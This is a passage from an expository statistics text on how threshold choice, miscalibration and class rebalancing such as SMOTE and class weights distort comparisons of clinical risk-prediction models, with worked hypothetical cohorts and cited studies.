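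Two operating points are sometimes enough to tell which model is better at a given sensitivity. At its F2 threshold, A leaves 11 cases and 377 non-cases in the low-risk group. If the hospital also flagged 36% of that group at random, it could expect to catch 4 more cases and raise 137 more false alarms, for a total of 18 cases and 235 false alarms. B catches the same number of cases but raises 294 false alarms. Lowering A's threshold would do at least as well as flagging at random, unless A ranks its low-risk patients worse than chance. A is therefore the better choice for someone who wants a sensitivity of 0.73. The two points don't show whether A is also better at a specificity of 0.79, because B's sensitivity there could in principle be anything up to 0.73.

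### When the curves cross

A has the higher ROC curve throughout, so the only problem is that the F2 thresholds hide this. With other pairs of models, neither is better throughout. For example, two hypothetical models, C and D, are tested on the same cohort. C detects a sign that 10 of the 25 cases have and no non-case has, ranks those 10 patients at the top, and ranks everyone else at random. D identifies 190 of the 475 non-cases as clearly safe, ranks them at the bottom, and ranks everyone else at random. Both have an AUROC of 0.70.

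| False alarms | Cases found by C | Cases found by D |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | 11 | 2 |
| 178 | 16 | 16 |
| 285 | 19 | 25 |

C suits a hospital with enough staff to check only 35 patients, while D suits one that wants to send patients home without missing anyone. If a paper reported C's results from the first row and D's from the last, D would have the higher sensitivity and C the higher specificity. Neither model is better overall, and further analysis would not change that.

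The curves crossed in a study of 274 patients referred to a heart hospital in São Paulo, 51 of whom had an adverse outcome. In *Enhancing tertiary cardiology triage with vectorcardiographic features*, da Costa, Uemoto and colleagues (2026) predicted which patients would have one and ranked their models by F2. They chose thresholds that gave every model 94% sensitivity on the test data. The percentages they reported imply that the test data contained 17 cases and 65 non-cases.

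| | Standard ECG measurements | Risk factors |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.595 | 0.625 |
| F2 | 0.59 | 0.55 |
| Cases found (of 17) | 16 | 16 |
| False alarms (of 65) | 52 | 61 |

The model based on risk factors had the higher AUROC but the lower F2. Unequal sensitivity can't explain this disagreement. The risk-factor model was worse at a sensitivity high enough to find nearly every case, so it must have been better at some lower sensitivity. For a triage tool that should miss almost nobody, the F2 ranking is more relevant than the AUROC one, although a difference of nine false alarms in such a small test set could easily be chance. A third model, which combined both sets of measurements with more detailed ones from the ECG, had a higher AUROC and F2 than either model.

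### Nine extra cases on chest X-rays

Duncan, Dudman and colleagues (2026), in *Flagging urgent suspicion of lung cancer with AI CXR algorithms*, compared two models at two pairs of thresholds, so their results show how much the choice of thresholds mattered. They used commercial software that gives each chest X-ray a probability for each of 22 findings, such as a nodule or a cavity. One model combined five findings that radiologists had chosen, and the other combined four that a statistical procedure had selected. The event was an urgent suspicion of lung cancer, which a panel of radiologists judged to be present in 77 of the 979 test images.

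The team first set each model's threshold to maximize the Youden index. They then switched to thresholds that flagged 15% of the training images, a limit based on how many scans the local radiology department could handle.

| | Five-finding model | Four-finding model |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.863 | 0.872 |
| Youden thresholds: cases found | 55 | 64 |
| Youden thresholds: false alarms | 143 | 169 |
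| 15% thresholds: cases found | 43 | 46 |
| 15% thresholds: false alarms | 83 | 76 |

At the Youden thresholds, the four-finding model found nine more cases, a significant difference in sensitivity (p = 0.027). At the 15% thresholds it found three more (p = 0.47), and the AUROCs did not differ significantly (p = 0.50). The significant result was therefore weak evidence for the four-finding model. A test comparing two sensitivities shows whether the classifications differ by more than chance, but it cannot separate the effect of the model from the effect of the threshold. Here the four-finding model also produced 26 more false alarms.

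The four-finding model had a clearer advantage on a second set of 983 images, which included hospital inpatients, with a significantly higher AUROC (0.872 versus 0.841). At the Youden thresholds it found 16 more cases and raised 79 more false alarms. At the 15% thresholds it found 14 more cases and raised 18 more false alarms. Most of the extra cases therefore seem to reflect a better model, while the Youden threshold seems to account for most of the extra false alarms.

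### Giving every model the same threshold

Many papers don't tune the threshold and classify patients at a predicted risk of 0.5 with every model. The same threshold can put two models at very different operating points, even if both are perfectly calibrated. The table shows sensitivity and specificity for A and B at a shared threshold.

| Shared threshold | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0.84 and 0.49 | 0.97 and 0.05 |
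| 5% | 0.69 and 0.69 | 0.56 and 0.56 |
| 10% | 0.40 and 0.89 | 0.01 and 1.00 |

B's predicted risks are all close to the average of 5%. A threshold slightly below 5% therefore puts nearly everyone in the high-risk group, and one slightly above it puts nearly everyone in the low-risk group. So B is the more sensitive model at 3% and the more specific one at 10%. At 50%, neither model would probably put anyone in the high-risk group.

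*A five-year risk prediction model of cardiovascular disease* shows a similar pattern in people with bipolar disorder in Sweden. Logistic regression and an ensemble of several models both had an AUROC of 0.77. At a shared threshold of 20%, the ensemble had higher specificity (0.96 versus 0.92) and lower sensitivity (0.23 versus 0.31). The paper says the ensemble "outperformed" regression on specificity, but that may only be because the ensemble gave fewer people a risk above 20%.

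The differences can be much larger at a threshold of 0.5. In *Non-Invasive Prediction of Metabolic Syndrome Using Explainable Machine Learning*, a nearest-neighbour model, which classifies people by the outcomes of those most similar to them, had a sensitivity of 94.5% and a specificity of 19.8%. A random forest had a sensitivity of 77.3% and a specificity of 62.9%. AdaBoost had an AUROC of about 0.70 but found very few cases at this threshold. The paper uses 0.5 as a standard threshold for comparison and says it isn't necessarily a good one for clinical decisions. It isn't necessarily a good one for comparing models either.

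Ventura, de Andrade and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Area Under the Receiver Operating Characteristic Curve*, used XGBoost to predict dialysis and death in 17,018 patients in hospital with Covid-19. At a threshold of 0.5, the sensitivity was 0.372 for dialysis and 0.718 for death, a gap of 35 percentage points. At 0.1, the gap was 8 points, with a sensitivity of 0.837 for dialysis and 0.921 for death, and a specificity of 0.87 for both. Ventura and colleagues conclude that an AUROC of 0.93 had hidden the dialysis model's poor ability to identify patients who would need treatment. The AUROC did not show how low the sensitivity would be at 0.5. But the model identified most of these patients at 0.1, so the low sensitivity reflects the threshold more than the model.

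### A language model against XGBoost

The choice of threshold can also reverse a ranking. *SDS screen-positive prediction from structured questionnaires in university students* (Yang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) compared language models with ordinary prediction models on a test set of 2,186 students, 534 of whom had screened positive for depression on a questionnaire. The models predicted this result from the students' answers to other questionnaires. One of the best language models was a small version of GPT-5.4, which received two worked examples and returned a probability for each student. The main measure was macro-F1, the average of the F1 for students who screened positive and the F1 for those who did not.

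| How the team set the thresholds | Macro-F1, GPT | Macro-F1, XGBoost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 for both | 0.732 | 0.674 |
| Highest Youden index in earlier data (0.38 and 0.174) | 0.702 | 0.660 |
| Specificity of at least 0.80 in earlier data | 0.726 | 0.738 |

XGBoost had the higher AUROC (0.846 versus 0.818) but a clearly lower macro-F1 at a threshold of 0.5, where it flagged too few students (sensitivity 0.316, specificity 0.979). Its macro-F1 was also lower at the Youden thresholds, even though the team had chosen both models' thresholds by the same criterion, because XGBoost then flagged too many students (sensitivity 0.871, specificity 0.622). When both models had a specificity of about 0.79 on the test data, XGBoost did slightly better.

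The threshold also affected the ranking of the language models. Yang and colleagues drew 1,000 random resamples of the students and ranked twelve combinations of language model and prompt in each. With a threshold of 0.5, GPT with two examples came first in 49% of the resamples and Gemini with four examples in 26%. With the Youden thresholds, Gemini came first in 99.9%. Gemini's lead depended on how the team had set the thresholds, but someone who saw only the second result would probably think it was beyond doubt.

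F-scores and AUROC also rank models differently in other studies. *Machine learning for enhancing the ablation outcomes using recurrence quantification analysis* classified electrical recordings of the heart. A naive Bayes model with an AUROC of 0.58 had a higher F1 than a nearest-neighbour model with an AUROC of 0.75 (67.8% versus 67.0%). *Prediction of early postoperative complications and transfusion risk* tested models on older patients who had spinal surgery. A support vector machine had an AUROC of 0.95 and an F1 of 0.56, while LightGBM, a method similar to XGBoost, had an AUROC of 0.94 and an F1 of 0.67. These figures are consistent with a test set of 53 patients with 5 cases. Both models found all five cases, and the difference in F1 came entirely from three extra false alarms by the support vector machine, which a slightly higher threshold might have removed.

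### Different criteria, or tuning only one model

If a team chooses each model's threshold by a different criterion, it can produce almost any ranking. If the team tunes A by F1 and B by the Youden index, A has a sensitivity of 0.33 and B has 0.56. If it swaps the criteria, A has 0.69 and B has 0.35. A paper that reports each model at its "optimal threshold" without naming the criterion could contain either result.

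Tuning only one model's threshold can have an even larger effect. If the team tunes B's threshold by F2 and leaves A's at 0.5, B has a sensitivity of 0.73, while A's sensitivity is close to zero. Uneven tuning is most likely to favour a new model, since researchers have more reason to tune their own model than an older one.

### Comparators without an adjustable threshold

Some comparators have only one operating point. A doctor admits a patient or doesn't, a rule gives a yes or a no, and a language model may answer only "high risk" or "low risk". Analysts can still adjust the other model's threshold, so the fairest comparison sets it to give the same specificity or the same sensitivity as the comparator.

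The chest X-ray study included a comparator of this kind. The software's vendor had set a separate threshold for each finding, and the vendor's rule flagged an image if any finding exceeded its threshold. On the test images, the rule found 33 of the 77 cases and raised 76 false alarms. At its Youden threshold, the four-finding model found 64 cases but raised 169 false alarms. At its 15% threshold, the model found 46 cases and happened to raise 76 false alarms, the same number as the rule. The model was therefore better than the rule, but its advantage at an equal number of false alarms was 13 cases, compared with 31 at its Youden threshold.

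Comparing AUROCs would have been no fairer, because the AUROC of a model with a full curve reflects all its operating points, while a yes-or-no rule has only one. If straight lines join that point to the bottom-left and top-right corners of the ROC graph, the area underneath is the average of sensitivity and specificity. For the vendor's rule this is 0.67, close to the AUROC of 0.675 that Duncan and colleagues report.

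A point score may also have fixed thresholds in practice. NEWS, which hospitals use to detect deteriorating patients, has published thresholds for moderate and high risk. *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence* recommends setting the more finely graded tool's thresholds to match NEWS's sensitivity at the moderate threshold and its specificity at the high threshold, and then comparing positive predictive values.

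Comparing a model with the average of a group of doctors can also make the model look better than it is. Suppose two doctors rank patients exactly as well as model A does, but one is more cautious. The cautious doctor has a sensitivity of 0.84 and a specificity of 0.49, and the other has 0.40 and 0.89. Their average sensitivity is 0.62 and their average specificity is 0.69. At a specificity of 0.69, model A has a sensitivity of 0.69, so it appears to beat the average doctor even though it is no better than either of them. This happens because ROC curves usually bend outwards, so the average of two points on a curve lies below it. Comparing the model with each doctor separately avoids the problem.

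If a language model answers only yes or no, researchers can try asking it the same question several times and using the share of "yes" answers as a rough score, but this works only if the answers vary. When Yang and colleagues ran each model ten times on 2,258 students from another year group, GPT's classification changed for 24% of the students and Gemini's for only 1.5%. Asking Gemini repeatedly would therefore add hardly any new operating points.

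### Is the threshold part of the product?

If a hospital can't change a model's threshold, for example because the vendor has locked it, it makes sense to test the model and threshold together, since the hospital will use them together. The comparison is then between two products, and it should count B's 196 extra false alarms as well as its higher sensitivity.

F2 weighs missed cases against false alarms differently for the two models, so the team cannot defend the thresholds by saying it chose F2 because it cares more about missed cases. One missed case counts as much as 14 false alarms at A's threshold and 22 at B's. Each extra case that B finds comes with about 50 more false alarms, which is too many even if a missed case counts as much as 22.

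The objection is weaker when the hospital can change the threshold, which is usually far easier than replacing the model. Duncan and colleagues changed only how they combined and thresholded the outputs of the vendor's software, and they found 13 more cases without any extra false alarms. Similarly, a hospital that wants B's sensitivity can get it by lowering A's threshold, with 130 fewer false alarms than with B.

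## Why the same threshold means different things in miscalibrated models

A team can avoid tuning thresholds by choosing one for clinical reasons, such as a risk of 10%, and applying it to every model. This works only if a predicted risk of 10% means the same thing in each model. If a model overestimates risk, the effect is the same as lowering its threshold, and underestimating risk has the opposite effect.

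Suppose a programming error makes model B double or triple everyone's predicted odds of the event. The table compares these versions of B with model A in the invented cohort, using a 10% threshold for all of them.

| Model | Actual risk at the threshold | Cases found (of 25) | False alarms (of 475) | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 10 | 50 | 0.40 | 0.89 |
| B, calibrated | 10% | 0 | 2 | 0.01 | 1.00 |
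| B, odds doubled | 5.3% | 12 | 176 | 0.49 | 0.63 |
| B, odds tripled | 3.6% | 23 | 402 | 0.91 | 0.15 |

All three versions of B rank the patients identically, with an AUROC of 0.58. Yet the version that triples the odds detects more than twice as many cases as A. Anyone comparing sensitivities at the shared threshold would choose that version, even though B is the worse model and that version is its most poorly calibrated.

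### Recalibrating a model for ovarian tumours

The same thing happens with real patients, as Van Calster and colleagues found with ADNEX, the ovarian tumour model described earlier. Of the 894 women in their data, 434 had a malignant tumour, so the event is not rare and small numbers do not explain the results below.

ADNEX's predicted risks were too low for these women. They added up to about 353 malignant tumours, 81 fewer than the actual number. Van Calster and colleagues corrected the risks with a simple formula that ranked the women in the same order, then applied the 10% threshold again.

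| | Before recalibration | After recalibration |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.911 | 0.911 |
| Sensitivity | 0.954 | 0.984 |
| Specificity | 0.643 | 0.415 |
| Accuracy | 0.794 | 0.691 |
| F1 | 0.818 | 0.756 |
| Youden index | 0.597 | 0.399 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.133 | 0.118 |
| Net benefit | 0.443 | 0.444 |

Both columns describe the same model, and recalibration did not change how it ranks the women. Before recalibration, a predicted risk of 10% corresponded to an actual risk of about 20%. Afterwards it corresponded to about 10%, so more women reached the threshold. The model then flagged 427 malignant tumours instead of 414, and 269 benign ones instead of 164. If the columns had been labelled as two different models, most readers would probably have preferred the first.

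That is 105 more false positives for 13 more cancers found, or about eight per extra cancer. A surgeon who chooses a threshold of 10% accepts up to nine false positives for each cancer found, so the change is a slight improvement. Net benefit, which at this threshold subtracts a ninth of a true positive for each false positive, therefore rises slightly. The Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted risk and the outcome (1 or 0), also improves. Van Calster and colleagues fitted the correction to the same women they tested it on, which makes the Brier score look too good, but the effect must be small with 434 events and only two numbers to estimate.

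### Proper and improper measures

A measure is proper if, on average, no wrong model can score better than the correct probabilities. The Brier score is strictly proper, so only the correct probabilities achieve the best average score. Net benefit and AUROC are semi-proper, so some wrong models can match the correct probabilities but not beat them. At a fixed clinical threshold, sensitivity, specificity, accuracy, F1 and the Youden index are all improper.

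Van Calster and colleagues demonstrated this by simulating 2,000 datasets of 1,000 people each, in which they knew everyone's true risk. About 30% of the people had the event, and the threshold was 10%. The researchers then distorted the true risks in several ways and recalculated each measure.

| Risks used | Accuracy | F1 | Youden index | Brier score | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.408 | 0.500 | 0.135 | 0.177 | 0.231 |
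| Too low (log odds reduced by 1) | 0.611 | 0.559 | 0.334 | 0.203 | 0.210 |
| Too extreme (log odds doubled) | 0.631 | 0.562 | 0.345 | 0.190 | 0.204 |

Both miscalibrated models score higher than the correct one on accuracy, F1 and the Youden index. A threshold of 10% corresponds to an actual risk of 23% in the model whose risks are too low, and 25% in the model whose risks are too extreme. F1 is highest when the threshold on actual risk is half the maximum F1, which is about 0.56 in this simulation, so that threshold is about 28%. Miscalibration improves F1 by moving the actual risk at the 10% threshold closer to 28%, but a clinician who wanted to act at a 10% risk would make worse decisions with these models.

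Van Calster and colleagues say that F1, balanced accuracy and the Youden index become semi-proper if the threshold equals the prevalence. This is true of balanced accuracy and the Youden index, but it held for F1 in the simulation only because the prevalence (0.304) happened to be close to half the best F1. In the invented cohort, where the prevalence is 5%, model A has an F1 of 0.18 at a threshold of 5%. If model A underestimated risk, so that an actual risk of 12% was predicted as 5%, its F1 at the same threshold would rise to 0.24.

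The net reclassification index (NRI) is also improper. Researchers use it to judge whether a new marker improves an existing model. It is the net proportion of cases that the new model moves to a higher risk category plus the net proportion of non-cases that it moves to a lower one. With a single threshold, the NRI equals the change in the Youden index. Replacing the recalibrated ADNEX model with the original would therefore give an NRI of about +0.20, which looks like a substantial gain.

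Pepe, Fang and colleagues (2013), in *The Net Reclassification Index (NRI)*, warn that a large NRI may simply be due to miscalibrated models. They prefer net benefit, the Brier score and measures derived from the ROC curve, because miscalibration cannot make these large. The abstract of the journal version reports that the NRI is likely to be positive even when the new marker has no information about the outcome. Testing on a large, independent dataset doesn't prevent this.

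### How to check calibration

The simplest check is the observed-to-expected ratio, which is the number of events divided by the sum of the predicted risks. For ADNEX it was 1.23, so there were 23% more malignant tumours than the model predicted.

The calibration intercept measures the same kind of error on the log-odds scale. If L is the log odds of a patient's predicted risk, the analyst fits the model

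log odds of the event = a + L

to the test data. The intercept a is 0 if the risks are right on average, positive if they are too low and negative if they are too high. For ADNEX it was 0.81, so the actual odds were on average a little over twice the predicted odds.

A model can have the right average and still be wrong for most patients, for example if its high risks are too high and its low risks too low. To detect this, the analyst also estimates a coefficient for L:

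log odds of the event = a′ + bL.

Here b is the calibration slope. A slope below 1 means the predicted risks are too extreme, and a slope above 1 means they are too close together. ADNEX had a slope of 0.93, so the spread of its risks was about right. Using the equation's result as the new log odds can correct the risks. Van Calster and colleagues applied this method, called logistic recalibration, to ADNEX. As long as b is positive, recalibration keeps the patients in the same order of risk, so it cannot change the AUROC.

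The operating point depends on whether the predicted risks are right near the threshold, which a smoothed calibration plot shows but the intercept and slope don't. The plot gives the observed event rate at each predicted risk, and the curve of a well-calibrated model follows the diagonal. Van Calster and colleagues consider this plot the most informative check. Summary numbers such as the expected calibration error, which averages the gap between predicted and observed risk over groups of patients, don't show whether the risks are too high or too low.

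### What 25 events can show

All these checks need events. The table gives the range in which 95% of results would fall if models A and B, both perfectly calibrated, were each tested on 500 patients with about 25 events. The ranges are large-sample approximations.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Observed-to-expected ratio | 0.6 to 1.4 | 0.6 to 1.4 |
| Calibration intercept | −0.4 to 0.4 | −0.4 to 0.4 |
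| Calibration slope | 0.6 to 1.4 | −0.4 to 2.4 |

The intercept would usually be enough to detect that B had doubled everyone's odds, a shift of 0.69 on the log-odds scale, but not an error half that size. The slope gives little information about A and almost none about B, because B's risks vary so little. These ranges fit the published results. *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models* (van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues, 2022) had 140 events in its test data and reported a 95% confidence interval for the intercept from −0.16 to 0.26, about half as wide as the range here.

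The plot is no more precise. If the analyst divides the 500 patients into ten equal groups by predicted risk, the top group under model A would contain about nine cases, and the other nine groups would share the remaining 16. Nine cases among 50 patients are compatible with an actual risk from 10% to 31%. A smoothed curve looks neater but adds no information. A statistical test of calibration can also mislead, because with so few events a non-significant result is likely even if the model is clearly miscalibrated. Van Calster and colleagues mention early recommendations of at least 100 to 200 events for assessing a model, and say that comparing the calibration of several models often takes more.

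Recalibration has the same limitation. If a team used 25 events to correct only model A's intercept, the new intercept could easily be off by 0.4 in either direction. The model's true sensitivity at a 10% threshold could then be anywhere from 0.25 to 0.57. With 25 events, a team can detect and roughly correct a gross error, but can't ensure that two models have comparable thresholds.

### Oversampling, SMOTE and class weights

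Gross errors are common, partly because many developers deliberately change the balance of cases and non-cases in the training data. They worry that a model trained on few cases will ignore them. The main methods are:

- Random oversampling, which copies cases until there are as many as non-cases.
- Random undersampling, which discards non-cases until the numbers are equal.
- SMOTE, which creates artificial cases between real ones. It picks a case and one of its nearest neighbours among the other cases, usually one of the nearest five, and places a new case at a random point on the line between them. Two patients aged 60 and 70 might produce an artificial one aged 64.
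- Class weights, which leave the data alone but make an error on a case count more during training.

SMOTE is especially popular. More than 34,000 works cite the original paper, half of them outside computer science (Intharah, Makjaroen and colleagues, 2026, *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic*).

The effect of simple reweighting on the predicted risks follows from a short calculation. Take all patients with the same predictor values, and let p be the share of them who have the event. If each case counts w times as much as each non-case, a model that fits the reweighted data correctly gives these patients a risk of

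p* = wp / (wp + 1 − p).

The odds are then p*/(1 − p*) = w × p/(1 − p). Every patient's odds are too high by a factor of w, and their log odds by ln w, so the ranking of patients doesn't change.

Balancing the invented cohort requires a w of 475/25, or 19, which raises the log odds by 2.94. Patients with actual risks of 1%, 5% and 10% then get predicted risks of 16%, 50% and 68%. Using the default threshold of 0.5 on the balanced model is therefore the same as using a threshold of 5% on the original one. Since 5% is the prevalence, it is also the Youden threshold, where model A has a sensitivity and a specificity of 0.69.

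Balancing the data is thus largely a hidden way of lowering the threshold. It also implies that one missed case is as bad as 19 false alarms, a ratio the developers may never have considered. The ratio can be much larger. *Prediction models for self-harm and suicide*, a systematic review, describes a suicide model whose developers gave people who died by suicide a weight of 124/125 and everyone else 1/125. With these weights, the formula turns an actual risk of 1 in 125 into a predicted risk of 50%.

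### Tests on simulated and clinical data

Van den Goorbergh and colleagues compared logistic regression models trained on balanced and unbalanced data in 24 simulated scenarios. No balancing method systematically improved the AUROC, and undersampling often reduced it. Balancing made the predicted risks far too high, by about as much as the formula predicts. With a 1% event rate, for example, the formula gives a calibration intercept of −4.6, and the median intercepts were −4.5 or lower.

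In one study, researchers trained models to detect ovarian cancer in premenopausal women, about a fifth of whom had it. At a threshold of 0.5, ordinary logistic regression had a sensitivity of 31% and a specificity of 96%. Either balancing the training data or lowering the threshold to 0.192, the share of women with cancer in the training data, raised sensitivity to around 70% and reduced specificity to around 75%. Unlike lowering the threshold, balancing the data made the predicted risks unusable as estimates of a woman's actual risk. If a doctor referred women with a predicted risk of 30% or more, the balanced models had a negative net benefit, meaning that using them was worse than referring nobody.

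Carriero, Luijken and colleagues (2024), in *The harms of class imbalance corrections for machine learning based prediction models*, extended the comparison to six algorithms, including random forests and XGBoost. In all 18 scenarios, models trained without balancing were calibrated at least as well as those trained with it. Balancing made the predicted risks too high, and recalibration did not always correct them.

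Real clinical data give similar results. In *Tipping the Balance*, Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026) retrained published models on ten datasets with over 600,000 patients in total. Balancing lowered the AUROC by a median of 0.002 to 0.01, depending on the method, and worsened the Brier score by 0.029 to 0.080. The formula predicts their calibration intercepts in some cases but not in others. The predicted intercepts below are calculated from the prevalence.

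| Outcome and model | Prevalence | Predicted intercept | Oversampling | Undersampling | SMOTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coronary artery disease, logistic regression | 11.1% | −2.08 | −2.08 | −2.12 | −2.05 |
| Self-reported diabetes, neural network | 13.9% | −1.82 | −1.71 | −1.83 | −1.47 |
| Undiagnosed diabetes, XGBoost | 4.0% | −3.18 | −3.27 | −3.42 | −1.81 |
| Death in intensive care within 48 hours, gradient boosting | 4.6% | −3.03 | −0.91 | −3.16 | −0.36 |

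For logistic regression, the formula is almost exact with all three methods. For the more flexible models, it works well with undersampling but can fail badly with oversampling and SMOTE, probably because a flexible model can separate the copied or artificial cases from the rest of the data. Those cases then raise the predicted risk only for patients who closely resemble them.

Models trained on the same balanced data can still have different hidden thresholds. For undiagnosed diabetes, Andersen and colleagues also tested AutoGluon, software that combines many models automatically. After oversampling, its intercept was −1.36, compared with −3.27 for XGBoost. A threshold of 0.5 therefore corresponded to an actual risk of roughly 20% for AutoGluon and 4% for XGBoost. If a paper reported the two models' sensitivities at 0.5, XGBoost would probably look much better at finding diabetes, even though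 their AUROCs were almost equal (0.82 and 0.83).

The formula can also reveal unreported balancing. In the same study, a logistic regression for cardiovascular death had an intercept of −3.30 even when trained on the "original" data. Only about 3% of the patients died, so full balancing would give about −3.4. The model's developers had probably used class weights already.

### Milder results from tree-based models

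Liu (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, tested random forests and gradient boosting on five public datasets and reached a more favourable view of SMOTE. On average, SMOTE raised the expected calibration error only from 0.052 to 0.061, while the AUROC rose from 0.850 to 0.867. Class weights raised the calibration error less (to 0.058), and undersampling raised it much more (to 0.186). Recalibrating the SMOTE models on held-out data reduced their error to 0.021, below that of the untreated models.

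These averages are less reassuring when the event is rare. In the dataset with the fewest events, 1.4% of the observations were cases, and SMOTE raised the average calibration error from 0.008 to 0.019, which is larger than the average risk. A model that gave everyone a risk of zero would have had an error of 0.014.

Undersampling raised the error in this dataset to 0.395. Liu attributes this mainly to the small training sets of about 50 observations, because a model trained on another balanced sample of the same size did equally badly. But that sample was also balanced, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of size from the effect of balancing. According to the formula, balancing alone would turn a risk of 1.4% into 50%, which is easily enough to produce such an error.

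Liu also found that subtracting the known shift from the log odds, which corrects the risks after undersampling, doesn't work for SMOTE. SMOTE changes what the cases look like as well as how many there are. This is unfortunate for small studies, because recalibration requires events and the subtraction doesn't.

Some researchers also balance the data before setting aside test patients. Intharah and colleagues estimate that this happens in 37% of SMOTE applications. Half of the test patients are then cases, so the inflated risks can appear well calibrated, and precision and F1 rise. For model A at the balanced threshold of 0.5, both would be about 0.69 in such a test set, compared with a precision of 0.10 and an F1 of 0.18 in the real cohort.

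### The case for weighting

Lazic (2025) defends class weights in *A Weighted-Likelihood Framework for Class Imbalance in Bayesian Prediction Models*. He argues that researchers should specify a threshold in advance, but that the best threshold depends on the class imbalance and so differs between studies. Choosing it afterwards is unreliable because thresholds estimated from data are often unstable. With class weights, 0.5 is often suitable, so researchers don't have to estimate a threshold.

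Lazic's example has 100 simulated observations, including 13 cases. The weighted and unweighted models have the same AUROC, 0.83. At a threshold of 0.5, weighting raises the sensitivity from 0.15 to 0.69 and lowers the specificity from 0.99 to 0.68. It also changes the calibration intercept from 0.07 to −2.00, close to the −1.90 given by the formula. He acknowledges the miscalibration and notes that recalibration needs a larger sample than this one.

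The unweighted model with a threshold of 0.13, the share of cases, would have had nearly the same sensitivity and specificity as the weighted one. Neither model needs a search for the best threshold, which he rightly calls unreliable with only 13 cases. His argument that the best threshold depends on the imbalance applies to thresholds chosen by criteria such as F1 and the Youden index, but not to a threshold based on the harm of each kind of error, which researchers can set before they see the data.

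Lazic's better argument is that weights can also represent harms. If a missed case is nine times as bad as a false alarm, a team can give cases nine times the weight and keep the threshold at 50%. For a well-fitting model, this is equivalent to a threshold of 10% without weights. The weighted model is harder to adjust, though. A doctor who thinks a missed case is 20 times as bad can lower the unweighted model's threshold to about 5%, but has to undo the weighting before doing the same with the weighted model.

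### Taking a threshold to another hospital

A model that is well calibrated in one hospital may not be in another. Suppose a second hospital wants to use model A with a threshold of 10%, and 20% of its patients have the event, compared with 5% in the first hospital. Whether the model is well calibrated there depends on why the event is more common.

The patients may be sicker in ways the model takes into account, for example because they are older and have worse blood results. Their scores are then higher, and a predicted risk of 10% still means an actual risk of 10%. Alternatively, the higher event rate may be caused by something the model doesn't include. The scores of cases and non-cases then have the same distributions as before, and the predicted risks are too low. The odds of the event are 4.75 times as high as in the first hospital, so a predicted risk of 10% means an actual risk of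 35%.

| Model A at a threshold of 10% | Actual risk at the threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| First hospital (5% have the event) | 10% | 0.40 | 0.89 |
| Second hospital (20%), scores reflect the difference | 10% | 0.91 | 0.38 |
| Second hospital (20%), scores don't reflect it | 35% | 0.40 | 0.89 |
| The same, after recalibration | 10% | 0.91 | 0.38 |

In the second row, the model is perfectly calibrated, but its sensitivity and specificity are very different from those in the first hospital. In the third row, sensitivity and specificity are the same as in the first hospital, but the model is badly miscalibrated. Similar sensitivity and specificity in two hospitals therefore don't show that the threshold means the same thing in both.

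If the second hospital chose 10% because it would accept nine false alarms to find one more case, it should recalibrate the model in the third row. Among 500 patients, including 100 cases, recalibration would find about 51 more cases and raise about 206 more false alarms, or about four per extra case. The hospital could tell that the model needed recalibration from its observed-to-expected ratio, which would be about 3.4 because the uncorrected model A would predict about 30 cases.

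## Choosing the threshold and measuring accuracy on the same patients

Anyone who knows the bell curves behind models A and B can calculate the best threshold for each, but real research teams have only their patients' data. They often try every threshold on those patients, keep the one with the highest Youden index or F-beta, and report the sensitivity and specificity at that threshold as the model's accuracy. The reported values are too high on average, because the best of many results is usually partly due to luck. Statisticians call the amount by which these figures exceed the results on new patients "optimism". The chosen threshold is also unstable, so another team with the same model and similar patients may choose a very different one.

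### Ten patients and two thresholds

Suppose a model gives the risks below to ten patients, three of whom have the event. Each row's Youden index is calculated using the risk in that row as the threshold. In the last two columns, the patients with risks of 0.22 and 0.20 have swapped outcomes.

| Predicted risk | Event | Youden index | Event after the swap | Youden index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | yes | 0.33 | yes | 0.33 |
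| 0.55 | no | 0.19 | no | 0.19 |
| 0.45 | yes | **0.52** | yes | 0.52 |
| 0.35 | no | 0.38 | no | 0.38 |
| 0.28 | no | 0.24 | no | 0.24 |
| 0.22 | no | 0.10 | yes | **0.57** |
| 0.20 | yes | 0.43 | no | 0.43 |
| 0.12 | no | 0.29 | no | 0.29 |
| 0.08 | no | 0.14 | no | 0.14 |
| 0.05 | no | 0.00 | no | 0.00 |

Swapping the outcomes of two patients with almost the same predicted risk changes the best threshold from 0.45 to 0.22. Sensitivity at the best threshold rises from 0.67 to 1.00, and specificity falls from 0.86 to 0.57.

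In both versions the chosen threshold equals the predicted risk of one of the cases. This always happens unless patients share a score, because lowering the threshold to include one more case raises the index, while including one more non-case lowers it. The search therefore stops just after a gain in sensitivity, and each gain is large when there are few cases.

### Optimism with 25 events

A model that gives patients random scores has a true Youden index of 0 at every threshold. Its highest observed index is still above 0 in almost any dataset, and in large samples averages about

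0.63 / √(cases × non-cases / all patients).

For the invented cohort this is 0.63/√23.75, or 0.13. Model B's true index at its best threshold is 0.12, so random scores with a tuned threshold would have an apparent index about as high as B's true index.

A similar approximation for model A gives an average maximum index of 0.47, although the true maximum is 0.38. The best threshold is 5%, but the chosen threshold would fall between about 2% and 10% in 95% of such cohorts. A's true sensitivity is about 0.9 at a threshold of 2% and about 0.4 at 10%. The chosen thresholds would give an average index of 0.36 on new patients, so the optimism is about 0.11.

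This matters most when a team tunes the threshold for only one of the models it compares. Suppose a team tests model A twice on the same patients, once as an established score with a fixed threshold of 5% and once as a new model with a tuned threshold. On average, the "new" model would have a Youden index of 0.47 and the "old" one 0.38. Tuning both thresholds on the test patients doesn't fully solve the problem, because the inflation can differ between models. In this cohort, it is 0.13 for random scores and 0.09 for model A.

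### Resampling 44,503 depression questionnaires

Linnet and Brandt (1986), Ewald (2006) and Leeflang and colleagues (2008) had already described this kind of optimism. In the simulations of Leeflang and colleagues, a test's true sensitivity and specificity were both 84%, but both appeared to be about 90% in studies of 40 people and 86% in studies of 200.

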